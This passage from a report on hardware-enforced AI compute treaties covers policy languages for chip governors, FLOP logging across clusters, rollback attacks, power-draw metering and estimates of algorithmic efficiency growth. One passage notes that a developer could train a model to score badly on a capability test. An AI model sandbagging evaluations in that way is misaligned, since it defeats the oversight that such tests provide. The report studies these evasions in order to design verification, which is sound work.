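);

forbid(
    principal,
    action == Action::"ContinueTraining",
    resource
) when {
    context.petaflop * 105 > 100000000000
};
```

The two rules are short and easy to read, but they have a serious flaw. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. If a fault or an attacker removed the petaFLOP figure from the request, the second rule, which forbids training over the cap, would fail. Cedar would skip it, and the first rule would let the run continue. The programmer can fix this by deleting the second rule and changing the first to permit training only when the total is under the cap. Cedar would then deny any request that lacks the figure. Cedar's optional validator can also warn about missing data if someone has declared the figure as optional.

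Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so to return "cannot tell" as a separate verdict, the governor would have to send a second request with a different action. The version that Cutler and colleagues describe can multiply a number only by a constant, so it could not estimate FLOP by multiplying a chip's speed by its running time. Cedar also can't add up a list of sessions. The governor's firmware would have to do the multiplication and addition before it sent the request.

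Rego makes these calculations easy. It is the language of the Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that companies use for tasks such as checking whether new software may run on their servers. Rego grew out of Datalog, a database query language. This is the same cap in Rego:

```
package treaty

default verdict := "cannot tell"

limit := 1000000000

total := sum([s.petaflop |
    some s in input.sessions
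    s.model == input.model])

verdict := "compliant" if total * 105 <= limit * 100
verdict := "not compliant" if total * 95 > limit * 100
```

The program adds up the FLOP of all sessions that belong to the same model and returns one of three verdicts. Two sessions of 6×10^23 FLOP total 1.2×10^24, so the verdict is "not compliant". But if the programmer typed curly brackets instead of square ones around the list, Rego would build a set, which holds each value only once. The program would then count the two equal sessions as one and return "compliant". If the list of sessions were missing, the total would be zero and the verdict would also be "compliant".

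The languages also put the politically difficult decision, which sessions belong to one run, in different places. In the Rego version, the condition that compares models determines this, and the states that approve the ruleset can read and dispute that line. In the Cedar version, the firmware has already determined it, so a state that examined only the Cedar rule would not find the decision there.

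Cedar's advantage is that software can analyse its rules completely. A tool translates two rulesets into logical formulas and searches for a request that one allows and the other denies. If there is none, the rulesets are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues report that such checks took an average of 75 milliseconds for their example policies, and they know of no earlier authorisation language with a translation that is always exact and gives an answer. They also found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, but most of them worked at Amazon and they chose the examples.

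Rego might suit a different part of a treaty system. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for protecting cloud software, uses Rego to appraise attestation evidence by comparing a device's signed statement about its firmware with the expected values. A foreign verification office could do the same on its own computers, where speed and simplicity matter less than on the chip.

### Narrower and broader tools

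The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip in most modern PCs that guards cryptographic keys. Version 2.0 lets a key's owner attach a policy to it, a list of checks such as a valid signature, approved firmware, or a counter below a set value. The TPM releases the key only if the checks pass. A policy can require several checks together or offer alternatives, but it cannot include arithmetic.

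Engineers could cap a training job at 10^24 FLOP by encrypting each block of the job and attaching a policy to the key that requires a TPM counter to be below one million. Each unit would represent 10^18 FLOP, because a 64-bit TPM counter could not reach 10^24. An H100 running 8-bit operations at full speed would add a unit about every eight minutes. But the TPM cannot measure the computation, so the cap would depend on whichever program advances the counter doing so correctly.

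The eBPF system is more permissive. It runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier follows the paths the program could take and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will end and will use only the memory allowed to it. Because Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker, the verifier also rejects some harmless programs. The programs can use limited loops and store data between runs, so an eBPF cap could keep its own total. The verifier does not check that a program matches a treaty, so it would accept a program whose cap was set ten times too high.

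| Language | What it allows | What it lacks | A cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Comparisons, simple arithmetic, group membership | Sums over lists, memory between decisions | Easy if the firmware supplies the total |
| Rego | Sums over lists, several verdicts | Recursion, complete automatic analysis | Easy, including the rule for combining sessions |
| TPM 2.0 policies | Signatures, firmware checks, comparisons with a counter | Arithmetic | Possible only with a ready-made counter |
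| eBPF | Limited loops, integer arithmetic, stored data | Unlimited loops, fractional numbers | Possible, but the verifier does not check its meaning |
| General firmware | Any calculation the processor can do | Built-in limits | Possible, but a reviewer has to understand the whole program |

Treaty designers therefore have to choose between two kinds of update. The first replaces the governor's firmware, so the parties can add any check they can program. But each update could also contain any mistake or hidden function, and the approving states would have to review all of it. The second leaves the firmware fixed and changes only rules written in a small language. Reviewers then have much less to read, and tools like Cedar's can compare the old rules with the new ones.

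A small policy language is limited because its rules can use only the facts that the firmware supplies. If the parties had fixed the firmware before synthetic data became important, it might supply the number of connected chips and the training FLOP, but not the computation used to generate training examples for the model. No rule could then count that computation, even if the parties agreed on a limit. They would have to update the firmware, which would mean reviewing general code again.

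Petrie and colleagues faced this trade-off when they considered rules that bind future rules. The language would have to be general enough to stay useful and simple enough for people to work out what would count as a backdoor in it. The firmware underneath would also have to be correct from the start, because nobody could update it. They think this is probably infeasible for early versions.

A mixed system seems more practical. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number in a parameter file, within a preset range, could require fewer signatures than updating the whole system. The parties could require an intermediate number of signatures for changing the rules.

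### Where the facts come from

A rule is only as reliable as the facts it is checked against. Schneider illustrates this with a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. A ban on training likewise works only if the governor recognises every way of training. Petrie and Aarne discuss four ways to supply the facts, and each makes different rules possible.

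Logging needs the simplest rule language, because the rule on the chip only has to require that logging is on. The governor would copy the chip's memory at random times and store a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. In an audit, the developer would hand over the full copies, along with the code and training data that explain how one led to the next. Auditors could then judge matters that no rule language can express, but audits take skilled engineers a long time and expose the developer's secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying the auditors' access, or keeping the logs on site unless there is an incident.

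Automatic scanning needs no cooperation from the developer. The rule acts on a classifier's estimate of the workload, so it can be misapplied when the classifier is wrong. An operator who doesn't fear detection could also keep adjusting a prohibited job until the scanner passed it. Keeping the scanner's method secret would make this harder, but rival states would want to inspect the code before they trusted it. Running improved scanners on old logs would partly address the problem, since an operator who escaped detection once might still be caught.

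In a declared compute graph, the developer states which mathematical operations a job consists of and how data passes between them. If the developer declares the whole job in advance, the governor can check it before it starts. For some models, called mixtures of experts, the developer can't declare everything in advance because the data determines which parts of the model process it. The developer would have to declare each of these operations as it happened.

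The governor would then redo a random sample of the work to check the declarations. If 1% of the operations were falsely declared and the governor checked 500 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones would be about 0.7%. Storing the declarations is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of them per second, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second, or about 2.6 petabytes in a 30-day run. No single governor could store that much, so the governors would have to summarise the declarations together during the run. A FLOP total is one of the few facts that such a summary can preserve.

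Restricted frameworks avoid the need to interpret arbitrary programs. Developers could use the chip only through approved software, which might have no function for a prohibited operation, or might require them to enter the model's size before training. A rule could then compare the size they enter with a limit, with few false alarms. However, developers would have to adapt their work to the framework. Modifying an existing framework such as PyTorch would be quicker than building a new one, but PyTorch was not designed to resist attack.

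Petrie and Aarne would focus the most ambitious research on declarations made during the job and use simpler methods in the meantime. They expect such declarations to protect secrets better than audits and to be more reliable than scanning, but they need significant research before anyone can deploy them.

Turning legal terms into facts also takes legal judgement. Hublet and colleagues require that a rule be enforceable, that the system supply the events and controls the rule needs, and that the result be faithful to the law and understandable to lawyers and engineers. Software can automatically test only whether the rule is enforceable. Their case study started from an existing encoding of the data protection law with more than 900 formulas. They found inaccuracies in that encoding, but no legal experts took part in the case study.

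### Doubts about rules that run entirely on the chip

In the original flexHEG idea, the chip would apply the whole ruleset by itself, with no inspections and no reports to any authority. Petrie and colleagues came to doubt that this would work while writing their 2025 overview. Besides the problem of judging intent, many safety requirements for advanced AI are too vague for a chip to test automatically, especially when the operator is trying to defeat the test.

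A rule based on a capability test, such as "stop training if the model scores above 40", is easy to write in any of the languages above except a TPM policy, which would need the score as a stored value. However, a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues regard this as a very difficult open problem, and checking that no such training took place would be hard without exposing the developer's secrets.

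They also argue that a system without inspections would need almost flawless rules, update procedures and tamper protection, and that nobody could justify trusting it that much before the technology had been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations. States might also see a binding ruleset on their chips as a violation of their sovereignty.

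Petrie and colleagues therefore think the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea is to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to have no mechanism for forced updates. A binding commitment is a rule that the owner accepts voluntarily and cannot remove for a set period. A state could bind its chips to a cap of 10^24 FLOP for two years and let other states verify this, but those states could not load a stricter rule onto the chips without its consent.

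## Can a chip enforce a limit that adds up over months and thousands of chips?

A governor can enforce a two-year cap on training FLOP only if it has a record of what its own chip, and every chip that worked with it, did before. Rules that depend on such a record are stateful. A limit on the number of connected chips is stateless, because the governor can check it at any time without a record.

### What a cap on size or speed achieves

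A cap on cluster size limits how fast a training run can use computation, but not how much it can use in total. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and a training run uses 40% of that on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips then performs 4×10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If a treaty capped clusters at 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days, but the cap would never stop it. In three years, the smaller cluster could put 3.8×10^26 FLOP into one model.

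Drafters could set the cap low enough that even a year of training would stay under 10^26. At 40% utilisation, the cap would be about 7,900 chips, and half that once chips become twice as fast.

Governors could enforce a size cap with encryption. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator first declares which chips will exchange data. Each governor then generates a random key, encrypts everything its chip sends, and passes the key only to the declared partners. It checks their identities against a table of public keys or with an outside authority. Any other chip would receive data it could not read, so the rule only has to limit how many chips the operator declares.

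Engineers could also slow each chip down. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system, such as the cache that its cores share. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the controls needed very little extra circuitry. The simulations covered only inference, but if training also slowed by 80%, the 29-day run would take about 145 days.

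*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates that limits on the connections between chips could be in use in less than a year, while FLOP caps in hardware would have to wait for flexHEG development. Developers can partly get round connection limits by training across scattered sites, and they might get round a FLOP cap by splitting one job into several that each stay under it. To be useful, a counting system has to recognise those pieces as one job.

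### Counting one run across thousands of chips

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to send the FLOP count along with the data. Each governor keeps a log with one line for every source, meaning every chip whose work could have influenced the data now on its own chip. The scheme has four steps:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to erase its working memory, then switches it on again.
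2. The governor gives the new session a random identifier and sets its FLOP count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the governor puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving governor adds any sources that are new to it. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

To find the training total for a model, the governor adds up all the lines in the log that comes with the final weights.

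Petrie and Aarne use a small example to show why the log needs a line for each source. Chip A does 2,000 FLOP of work and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting A's work twice. With the log, B returns two lines, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own 2,000 logged, so it adds only B's line and gets 3,000.

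The error would also grow quickly. If the two chips kept passing the result back and forth without doing any more work, the single total would rise to 8,000, 13,000 and 21,000, and would exceed 28 million after 20 messages. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so a single total would soon be meaningless. Keeping the higher count for each session avoids this because a session's count never falls, so the higher figure is always the more recent one. Late or duplicate messages don't change the total.

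The log covers all work that could have influenced the model, which is more than the MIRI draft's definition of a training run seems to cover. If one group of chips generates synthetic training examples and sends them to the chips that train the model, the log includes the computation used to generate them. The count can omit work whose results never leave a chip. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating training examples as a possible example.

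The draft also leaves open whether discarded training attempts count towards a model's total. In practice, that would depend on whether the operator restarts the chips before trying again. If so, the new sessions begin at zero and the failed attempt is left out of the total. Otherwise, the old work stays in each session's count and is added to the new model's total. A technical annex would have to settle this, for example by requiring a restart between unrelated runs.

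#### The cost of carrying the log

Each line of the log needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a log with a million sources takes 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne round this to 30 megabytes and consider it insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange.

How much the log slows communication depends on the size of the messages. A fast network card moves about 100 gigabytes per second, so it sends the log in 0.3 milliseconds. A one-gigabyte message takes 10 milliseconds, so the log adds 3%. A one-megabyte message takes 0.01 milliseconds, so the log would take 30 times as long as the data. Even with 100,000 sources, the log would be about three times the size of that one-megabyte message. The receiving governor would also have to compare every line of the log for each message.

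Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could combine the counts of groups of chips. This would shorten the log, but the groups must not overlap. Otherwise two summaries could include the same chip, and the double counting would return.

A chip may also keep computing while it sends a long message, so the end of the message could depend on work done after the log went out. To cover this work, the governor adds an allowance to the count in advance and halts the transmission if the chip uses it up. The resulting overstatement doesn't accumulate, because receivers keep the highest count for each source rather than adding up successive counts. If the allowance were 10^15 FLOP, or one second of work at full speed, 100,000 chips would overstate the total by at most 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP limit.

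### Work that arrives disguised as data

The log covers only work on chips with governors, but training also uses outside data, such as text, images and users' questions. An operator could train a model up to the limit, save it, restart the chips and load the weights as if they were ordinary data, and the new log would start from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

An honest developer can avoid the problem because a saved model can leave the cluster with a signed certificate that contains its log. When the developer reloads the model, the governor reads the certificate and continues from the old total. The risk is that an operator withholds the certificate.

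Governors would therefore record the hash and size of any unexplained data as a separate source in the log. The operator could clear the data in two ways. First, an auditor could inspect it, perhaps by sampling, and sign a statement that people had produced it. But the auditor would see the developer's training data, and the method would work only as long as auditors could tell human work from a model's output.

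Alternatively, the rule could accept data only if an auditor or a public blockchain showed that its hash had existed for a minimum time. This would protect secrets, since nobody would have to read the data. However, developers could not train on recent news or user conversations until the delay had passed.

Small amounts of data could enter without an audit or a significant delay if the governor kept a running total. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, so an operator allowed one gigabyte a day would need 1,000 days to smuggle it in. Smuggling in a 10-gigabyte model would take only 10 days.

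Petrie and Aarne estimate that a cap of 10^26 FLOP with a three-month delay would stretch a run of 10^27 FLOP to at least 30 months, because it would take 10 restarts. That minimum is slightly too high, because ten blocks of 10^26 FLOP have only nine gaps between them. The run would take 27 months of waiting plus the computing time. The cluster of 100,000 chips would need 9.5 months to compute the ten blocks and would finish after about 36 months. A cluster ten times larger would finish after about 28 months.

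While one saved model waited out the delay, the operator could train another on the same chips. With 29-day blocks and a three-month wait, four models could take turns on one cluster, and all four would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 39 months. So the delay, like a size cap, slows each model's training but does not limit its total compute. Only audits of the incoming data could make the cap hold indefinitely.

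An operator might also run two clusters side by side and pass results between them as outside data. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might slow this meaningfully, and a governor with enough memory could create that delay by holding the data back.

### What keeping a record demands of the hardware

In the scheme above, the record travels with the data, so a restart can safely erase the chip's own count. A limit on the use of each chip would need a record that stays on the chip. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks on the chip hold an allowance that falls with each authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

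To limit a cluster of 100,000 chips to 10^26 FLOP, a treaty could give each chip an allowance of 10^21 FLOP. However, an operator with 200,000 chips could pool their allowances and train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. If inference also counted against the allowance, a company that mainly answered customers' requests would use it up without training anything.

A count that has to survive a power cut needs non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without electricity. Petrie and Aarne want enough of it to store months of logs, plus a small secure memory that would reveal changes to the rest. Encryption and signatures alone can't stop the operator from saving an old copy of the record and restoring it later, which is called a state rollback attack. If the record stood at 2×10^25 FLOP on Monday and 9×10^25 on Friday, the operator could switch the machine off and put Monday's file back. The signature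 on that file is genuine, so a governor that checked only the signature would continue from the lower figure.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can only increase. Each time the governor saves the record, it raises the counter and writes the new number into the file. When it restarts, it compares the number in the file with the counter, and it rejects Monday's file because that number is too low.

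If the power fails after the counter has gone up but before the new file is complete, the latest file on the disk is one number behind. According to *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), the secure program cannot distinguish this crash from an attack. If the governor then refused to start, it would penalize the operator for an accident, but accepting the file would let cheats through.

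With a FLOP counter, the governor could accept a file that is one step behind and add the most work the chip could have done since then. If the chip saves every minute, this would be at most about two minutes of work, or 1.2×10^17 FLOP per chip. A crash of all 100,000 chips would add 1.2×10^22 FLOP, which is 0.012% of a 10^26 limit. Dozens of such crashes would use up little of the limit, and a dishonest operator would gain nothing by loading the old file.

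Researchers have worked on rollback for more than a decade, mostly for secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep a program out of reach of the machine's owner. Hardware counters turned out to be slow and to wear out. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports only 13 increments per second with the counters on Intel's platform. *CRISP* (2024) describes TPM counters as slow and short-lived, and instead uses flash memory counters, which last much longer. For a governor that saved once a minute, speed would hardly matter, but wear would, because the counter would need about 2.6 million increments in five years.

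In other designs, machines in a group store one another's counters in their working memory. This is much faster, and a data centre has plenty of machines to form a group. But one operator controls the power supply to all of them, so a treaty could not rely on some of them staying on.

Training also involves rollbacks that should be allowed. After a fault, developers often return to an earlier saved version of the model and continue from there. Doing so must not restore any of the allowance that a chip has already used. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) addresses a similar need in cloud computing, which is to allow legitimate recovery while leaving a trail that others can audit.

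Chips also fail, and their replacements' counters start at zero. Software could add the old chip's total to the new count as an offset, as *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) does for enclaves that move between machines. A replacement for a chip that had run for two years at 40% utilisation would start with an offset of about 2.5×10^22 FLOP. If the old governor no longer worked, the parties would need a default, such as the most computation the chip could have done since its last signed statement.

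Any rule that covers a period, such as a yearly allowance, also needs a clock that the operator can't adjust. The governor could count the chip's own cycles instead, but then an operator could secretly leave a chip idle and save its permitted time for later.

### When the ruleset changes during a run

Training runs can last for months, so some would be under way when the parties changed the rules. Updating an enclave's program to apply the new rules could erase the count. Many enclaves encrypt their saved data with a key that depends on the program's code, so a changed program can't open the old file. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a system for small connected devices that preserves an enclave's state when the enclave is updated or moved to another device. It blocks outdated versions and accepts a newer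 one only through an update procedure that keeps the state.

A flexHEG cluster would probably have to restart to install new firmware, which would start new sessions. The developer would save the model with its certificate, install the update and reload the model. If the new firmware could not read the old certificate, it would treat the model as unexplained outside data, and a lawful run might have to wait three months. While an update spread through a cluster, chips with the old rules and chips with the new ones would also have to be able to read each other's logs.

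The log should record a separate count of operations for each number format, not a score calculated under the current rules. If the log held only the score, nobody could recalculate it when the parties changed the conversion. With separate counts, the run in the earlier example, with 4×10^23 operations each in 32-bit and 8-bit format, could be rescored as 5×10^23 after a switch to 32-bit equivalents. Three counts per source would lengthen each line from 28 bytes to 52.

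The parties would also have to decide what happens to a run that the new rules no longer allow. Suppose a model has used 6×10^25 FLOP when an update lowers the limit from 10^26 to 5×10^25. If the governor stops the run at once, the developer loses months of work that was legal at the time. If the run may finish under the old limit, developers have a reason to start large runs just before an expected update. To apply the old limit only to older runs, governors would need a record of when each run began. The log that Petrie and Aarne describe contains no dates, so the parties would have to add them before the first such update.

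### How accurate the count would be

The scheme assumes that each governor knows how many FLOP its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the governor could read the chip's performance counters, scan the programs the chip runs or estimate the number from the chip's power consumption. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that neither a secure way to read the counters nor monitoring firmware that can prove to outsiders that it is genuine exists yet.

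A flexHEG prototype that measures power exists, and power is hard to falsify without physical changes. But power doesn't reliably show how many FLOP a chip has performed. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix calculations on an Nvidia A100 and found that the energy for one operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, and the data being multiplied accounted for a factor of almost two. An operator can therefore do the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

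Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could not rule out, even if inspectors had confirmed the declared work and its number format. In the worst case, it was 116% of the most work the chip could have done in that format. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. A real chip may not reach this upper bound, but they also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If 41% could be hidden across the 100,000 chips, a secret run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 28 days. With much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, inspectors could reduce the bound to 5.9%. The measurements come from one type of chip whose clock speed the researchers could not control, so the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

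The nearest working tool is a classifier that detects training but does not add up how much has been done. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested it against 20 kinds of evasion in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. It was 98.2% accurate overall but much less accurate on the hardest disguises, and it needs readings that the operator cannot falsify.

Even a perfect meter might not measure what a treaty limits. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that the developer declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5×10^25. Both figures are correct, because the declared one excludes the repeated calculations. If the treaty limited the total operations on the chips to 10^26, this developer would reach the limit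 after 6.7×10^25 FLOP of useful training.

### Choosing between a cap and a count

Size caps are more exact than FLOP totals and much easier to prove. A governor can count its connected chips without error, and an inspector can test the rule by connecting one chip too many. To rely on a total of 8×10^25 FLOP, an inspector has to trust every entry in the log since the run began. Errors in the total also last longer. The next check can correct a miscount of connected chips, but a mistake in the total remains and may stop a lawful run months later.

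The difference in privacy is smaller. A detailed FLOP log shows how many chips took part and how they divided the work, which competitors would like to know. The owner would have to keep the log secret and give others only a signed statement that the total was below the limit. A size cap needs less information, but if an outside authority approves each cluster, it learns the cluster's layout before the work begins. Petrie and Aarne see this as potentially useful transparency, but a state might not accept it for a military data centre.

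Inspectors could also check the limit without a total stored on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate all the computation in a group of clusters and check that declared jobs account for nearly all of it. They could measure it in chip-hours, of which the 100,000 chips provide 72 million in 30 days. If declared jobs accounted for 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million could produce at most 1.3×10^25 FLOP at full speed. This is well below 10^26, but eight such months could add up to more than that.

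The method also depends on honest declarations. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training when the whole facility is working on one training run. Inspectors would have to re-run samples of the declared jobs to detect this.

For a treaty in the next few years, a size cap is more realistic, since engineers could plausibly deploy it before they had a reliable FLOP meter. Later, the parties could use both. If clusters were capped at 10,000 chips, an operator who defeated every counter would still need 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would give inspectors time to notice. But a permanent size cap would also slow lawful training, so a permitted run of 9×10^25 FLOP would take 260 days. A ruleset could instead allow larger clusters only while the counters and logs were intact, and apply the size cap otherwise.

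## Why does a fixed compute threshold lose its meaning over time?

Even if governors could count every operation correctly, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would mean something different each year, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. The parties to a treaty would care about what models can do, and the FLOP figure is only a stand-in for that.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of computation yields. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take

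*C* / *g*^*t*

The table shows how many FLOP it would take after *t* years to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using four published growth rates. The last column uses the chips from the earlier example, which average 4×10^14 FLOP per second. Today, 100,000 of them would train the model in 29 days.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed after two years | Chips needed for a 29-day run |
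|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1.1×10^25 | 11,000 |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 2.8×10^24 | 2,800 |
| 16× | 3 months | 3.9×10^23 | 390 |
| 60× | 2 months | 2.8×10^22 | 28 |

In the last row, even the MIRI draft's rule on small clusters would not cover the capability. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and by its figures such a group would perform 2.8×10^22 FLOP in about 20 days.

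A developer could also obey a fixed limit every year and still build steadily more capable models, because training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9×10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute.

### How researchers estimate the growth rate

The figure of 3× is the oldest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each one measured how well a model predicted the next word in a standard collection of text. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error,

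*L* = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants. They then let *N* and *D* grow exponentially with the publication date, as though a newer model had more weights and data than it really did. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two growth rates add up to the growth in effective compute.

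By this method, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

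The 2024 method also assumes all developers are equally skilled at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's 2026 overview, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The overview's author also worked on the 2024 paper.

The figure of 6× comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used newer models and a wider range of skills. They combined 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into one capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that

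capability = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, on the assumption that Meta trained each generation in one way. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

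The result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give growth of about 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives about 20×, and the researchers don't know why. Their full range runs from 1× to 50×. They excluded distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, because part of a distilled model's ability comes from the computation used to train the larger one.

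The two highest figures come from MIRI's technical governance team. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025, including distilled ones. Aaron Scher, who wrote it, also led the MIRI draft treaty. For each of a series of scores on an index of 10 benchmarks, he found the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed to reach a given score falling 16× a year. An average weighted by his confidence in each line gives about 60×.

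As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the compute, which means the compute needed fell at a rate of about 40× a year. The newer model scored higher when it reasoned before answering, but even the versions without reasoning training were close in ability.

Scher's method tends to raise the result because it selects the model with the least training compute at each level, so a model whose compute has been underestimated sets the trend. The individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for their ability, were driving the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16× and an average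 of 44×. Shah accepted this and agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress. But he added that developers increasingly tune models for the benchmarks, so their scores may improve faster than their real abilities.

Scher's and Shah's forecasts ended up close together. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model with about the same index score would be 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, while Shah predicted 3×10^23, a 13-fold fall. The index's tests change over time, so checking either forecast would mean testing newer models on the 2025 version.

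Newer work has not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's overview puts growth at around 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates about 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models and removed one improvement at a time. All the changes they could test this way gave a total gain of less than tenfold.

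Most of the gain Gundlach and colleagues found came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer design that current language models use. This gain grew with the size of the run. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated from these results to runs about 100,000 times larger than their own, so their yearly figure is also uncertain.

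If efficiency gains depend on scale, no single *g* applies to every threshold. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the measured rate of progress in image recognition could vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the chosen target, and that harder targets gave faster rates. A limit at the frontier might therefore go out of date faster than a lower one.

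### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the gap between the 6× and 60× figures comes from measuring two different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. It is fairly easy to measure, because the older model and the later models that match it with less compute all exist. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model has yet reached. To measure it directly, a researcher would have to find out what old methods could achieve with far more compute, and almost nobody runs that experiment.

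According to Scher, catch-up could be faster because a follower can train on data that the leading model generates, knows that the goal is achievable, and may be able to read how the leader did it. Distillation helps followers in particular. It can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but Epoch AI's overview points out that it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same amount of compute.

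States that wanted to keep an existing capability from spreading, such as help with making a biological weapon, would need a limit that followed the catch-up rate. If they wanted to stop anyone from building something more capable than today's best models, they would use the frontier rate instead. The MIRI draft's aim is closer to the second, so the 60× figure would overstate how quickly the draft's limits became too loose for that aim.

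A cap on compute would not stop frontier progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale if compute stayed constant, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier has advanced by about 0.55 units a year, so if the treaty froze the size of training runs and changed nothing else, progress would continue at a little more than half that speed. At that rate, developers would match the jump from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which was 0.56 units, about every two years.

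The treaty itself might slow efficiency growth. All these estimates come from a period when developers were increasing compute for notable models by a factor of 4.1 a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if most gains appear only at larger scales, restricting compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They suggest that developers can't easily identify the best ideas without large experiments, because some improvements look modest in small tests.

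But the gains may come more from better training data, and in that case a cap on compute would slow them much less. Epoch AI considers this likely in its overview, partly because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) describes tests that compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with changes in training text over roughly the same years. On a simple reading, which the testers themselves call naive, most of the progress came from better data. We can say with confidence only that *g* under a treaty would differ from *g* before it, and would probably be lower.

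### Capability that a training total misses

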